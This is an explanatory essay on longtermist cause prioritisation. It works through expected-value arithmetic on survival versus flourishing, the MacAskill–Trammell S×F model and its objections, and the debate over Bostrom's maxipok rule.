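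How strong a reason depends on two numbers. Suppose a pessimist values the human future at −0.1. If humans died out, there is a probability p that another civilisation would use the same resources, with results x times as bad. The expected value without humans is then −0.1 × p × x, so survival is the lesser evil only if

p × x > 1.

If another civilisation is as likely as not to replace us, it would have to be more than twice as bad as we are for this argument to work. It's hard to be confident of that given how humans treat animals. A civilisation that arose millions of years later would also reach fewer galaxies, so it would have to be worse still per galaxy. An optimist gets less from this argument, and may even care less about extinction than before, because another civilisation might create some of the value that humans would have.

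Work on preventing extinction can also prevent smaller disasters. Most of the things that could kill everyone, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, are much more likely to kill a large part of humanity and leave the survivors poorer, more frightened and perhaps crueller. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these smaller disasters has half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. This is one of their best arguments, because even someone who thinks the future is bad on balance has reason to avoid making it worse. It supports work such as vaccines and arms control, but it doesn't show whether the future is good.

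### How a small chance can decide the sign

Most people who imagine the future think about what is likely. The expected value can depend more on what is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a fairly good future, worth 0.1, and a 10% chance of one as bad as the best feasible future is good, worth −1. Then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01.

The future will almost certainly be good, but its expected value is negative. If the chance of the bad future were 9% instead, the expected value would be +0.001, but nobody can estimate the probability of a galactic tyranny to within one percentage point.

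A small chance of something wonderful matters just as much. If we take two percentage points from the fairly good future and give them to a best feasible one, the total becomes

0.88 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.008.

Anyone who is confident that the future is good or bad on balance must therefore be confident about both extremes, including how bad the worst futures are compared with the best. If the bad future is worth −9 rather than −1, a chance of just over 1% would cancel out the fairly good one. The chance needed is far smaller on a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi calculate that if common-sense utopia is about as good as any future could be, survival is bad in expectation once the chance that somebody turns every reachable star system into a hell exceeds about one in 10²².

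Attitudes to risk can also change the answer. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people who judge actions by their consequences should give more weight to the worst cases than ordinary expected value does, and that doing so sometimes favours extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the good future is worth +0.1 and the bad future is worth −1. If the bad future has only a 5% chance, the ordinary expected value of survival is +0.045. In one simple version of Lara Buchak's theory, you start from the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. That gives −1 + 0.95² × 1.1, or about −0.007, which makes extinction the better option. Anyone who would refuse a gamble like this for their own child should at least see the theory's appeal, though many people would treat this result as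 refuting it.

The balance seems more likely to be good than bad on views that weigh happiness and suffering about equally, mainly because so few people want suffering for its own sake. On views that weigh suffering much more heavily, it seems bad or at best unclear. Neither judgment is firm enough to justify ignoring the risk of a horrific future.

### The Surviving and Flourishing model

If the balance is positive but modest, it might do more good to improve the future than to make sure there is one. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, compare the two with a simple model. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to guarantee a future of almost no value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids such a loss both this century and later. Extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future the value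 1. The expected value of the future is then roughly proportional to

S × F.

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the product is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the best outcome certain, provided we survive, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

Nobody can do either of these things completely, but smaller changes follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk of not surviving.

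The ratio between the two gains is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S), which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. The first three rows below use values that MacAskill and Trammell consider, and the others use more pessimistic ones.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
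| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.002 | 0.808 | – |

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might put S at 0.3. If F is 0.1, flourishing still offers the larger gain, but by a factor of about four rather than 36. Survival offers the larger gain only if F is greater than S, as in the fifth row. Someone might choose numbers like those if they thought AI would probably kill everyone, but that anyone who aligned a superintelligent AI would have solved most other problems along the way.

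### Objections to the model

A large problem isn't worth working on if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection, and says it's why he isn't confident that Flourishing should come first. One laboratory can work on aligning AI and one country can stockpile masks for a pandemic, but rules for dividing galaxies or giving rights to digital minds need many governments to agree. Some of the people who would have to agree would lose money if they did. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, a new field of research may not produce anything in time.

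MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these two differences roughly cancel out. Since they think the problem is about 100 times larger, work on Flourishing would be about 100 times better. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least comparable in value, which is sensible because every number in the calculation is a guess. They also recall that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, even to them, and became tractable after years of research. But they could be remembering a success and forgetting other fields that never made progress.

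Another objection is that S and F may not be independent. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 0.19 if we survive. In a badly run one, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 0.01. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.1, as before. But if we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we have saved is then worth

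0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

on average, about a fifth of what we might have thought. Removing all the risk would therefore add only 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

The correlation could also go the other way. If computers turn out to be capable of much more than anyone expects, dangerous systems would be easier to build, making an AI takeover more likely, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same machines. The worlds we saved from AI would then be the ones with the most potential value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is probably stronger, though they admit this is debatable.

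The choice of 0 and 1 also affects the answer. If we discovered that the best futures could be twice as good as we had thought, F would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the ratio would rise from 36 to 76, even though our likely future had not got worse. The scale is even odder around 0, where MacAskill and Trammell count any outcome worth between −0.001 and 0.001 as a failure to survive. On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth about 10⁻²², so it falls into the same category as extinction, while a cruel empire worth −9 counts as surviving. Comparing "survival" with "flourishing" in ordinary language can therefore be quite misleading.

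The two factors change again if others might replace us. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually, which makes S higher than it looks. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence. This lowers F, because part of what we create only replaces what the aliens would have created. Suppose the expected future is worth 10 units and the best is worth 100, and aliens just like us would otherwise have used half of our resources. If the two civilisations split whatever they both want, humanity's expected and best possible contributions both fall by 2.5 units. F is then 7.5 ÷ 97.5, or about 0.077, instead of 0.1.

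MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If it's negative, as in the last row of the table, raising the chance of survival lowers the expected value. Correlation can produce this result even when the average future is good. Suppose the future is worth 0.22 in the well-run world and −0.02 in the badly run one. The average is still 0.1, but the future we would save by preventing a catastrophe is now worth −0.008.

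This wouldn't give anyone a reason to bring about extinction. That would mean killing everyone alive, which is monstrous on almost any moral view, and a failed attempt could leave the world crueller. Under the model, raising F is a better option, since it is good whether F starts above or below zero.

### Whether to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule seems to favour survival. Under this rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction and anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

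MacAskill and Assadi test the rule with an example. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and there is a 1% chance that they will. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

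P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future if we avoid it, and P′ and K′ are their values after the action. If K starts at 1, the world government adds 0.01 × 1 by making us safer and subtracts 1 × 0.05 by making the future worse. The net change is −0.04, yet maxipok recommends the world government because it raises P.

The rule would still work if nearly all likely futures were either excellent or worthless, since the only useful thing to do would be to move us from the second group to the first. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and consider three defences of it. The first is that any decent civilisation eventually becomes nearly ideal, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that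 value has a low upper limit, but badness probably has no matching limit, and bad futures can differ enormously. The third is that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than almost any other, so only futures devoted to it have much value. They are agnostic about the third but don't think it would justify the rule. Groups with different values may divide the universe, and if the people who want the best use could get 5%, 30% or 80% of the galaxies, the future could have any value between worthless and excellent.

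One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that dividing the universe could support Dichotomy instead. If a vast number of groups each went their own way, their successes and failures would average out, and the total would be about the same whatever anyone did. The best plan would then be to make sure we survive until that point. This argument works if nobody can affect the average, but the average depends on which values are common when the groups set out and on what rules bind them all. For example, a treaty against torture would improve every region.

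Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that MacAskill and Assadi have criticized a stronger principle than Bostrom's. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. To replace it, we would need another rule that works better in practice. Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. He suspects that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok.

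This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Both sides want to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a disastrous division of space, and they differ mostly about whether to call that preventing catastrophe or improving the future. They still disagree about smaller changes, such as whether good values should guide 30% of the galaxies or 35%. If value increases linearly with the number of galaxies guided by good values, and there are a billion galaxies, that difference is enormous, though no one would call it a catastrophe.

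Another commenter defends maxipok because rivals can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to risk ending the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. This is a good reason to build treaties around preventing catastrophe, but a weaker reason for individuals to ignore everything else, particularly when somebody offers safety in exchange for permanent power, as in the case of the world government.
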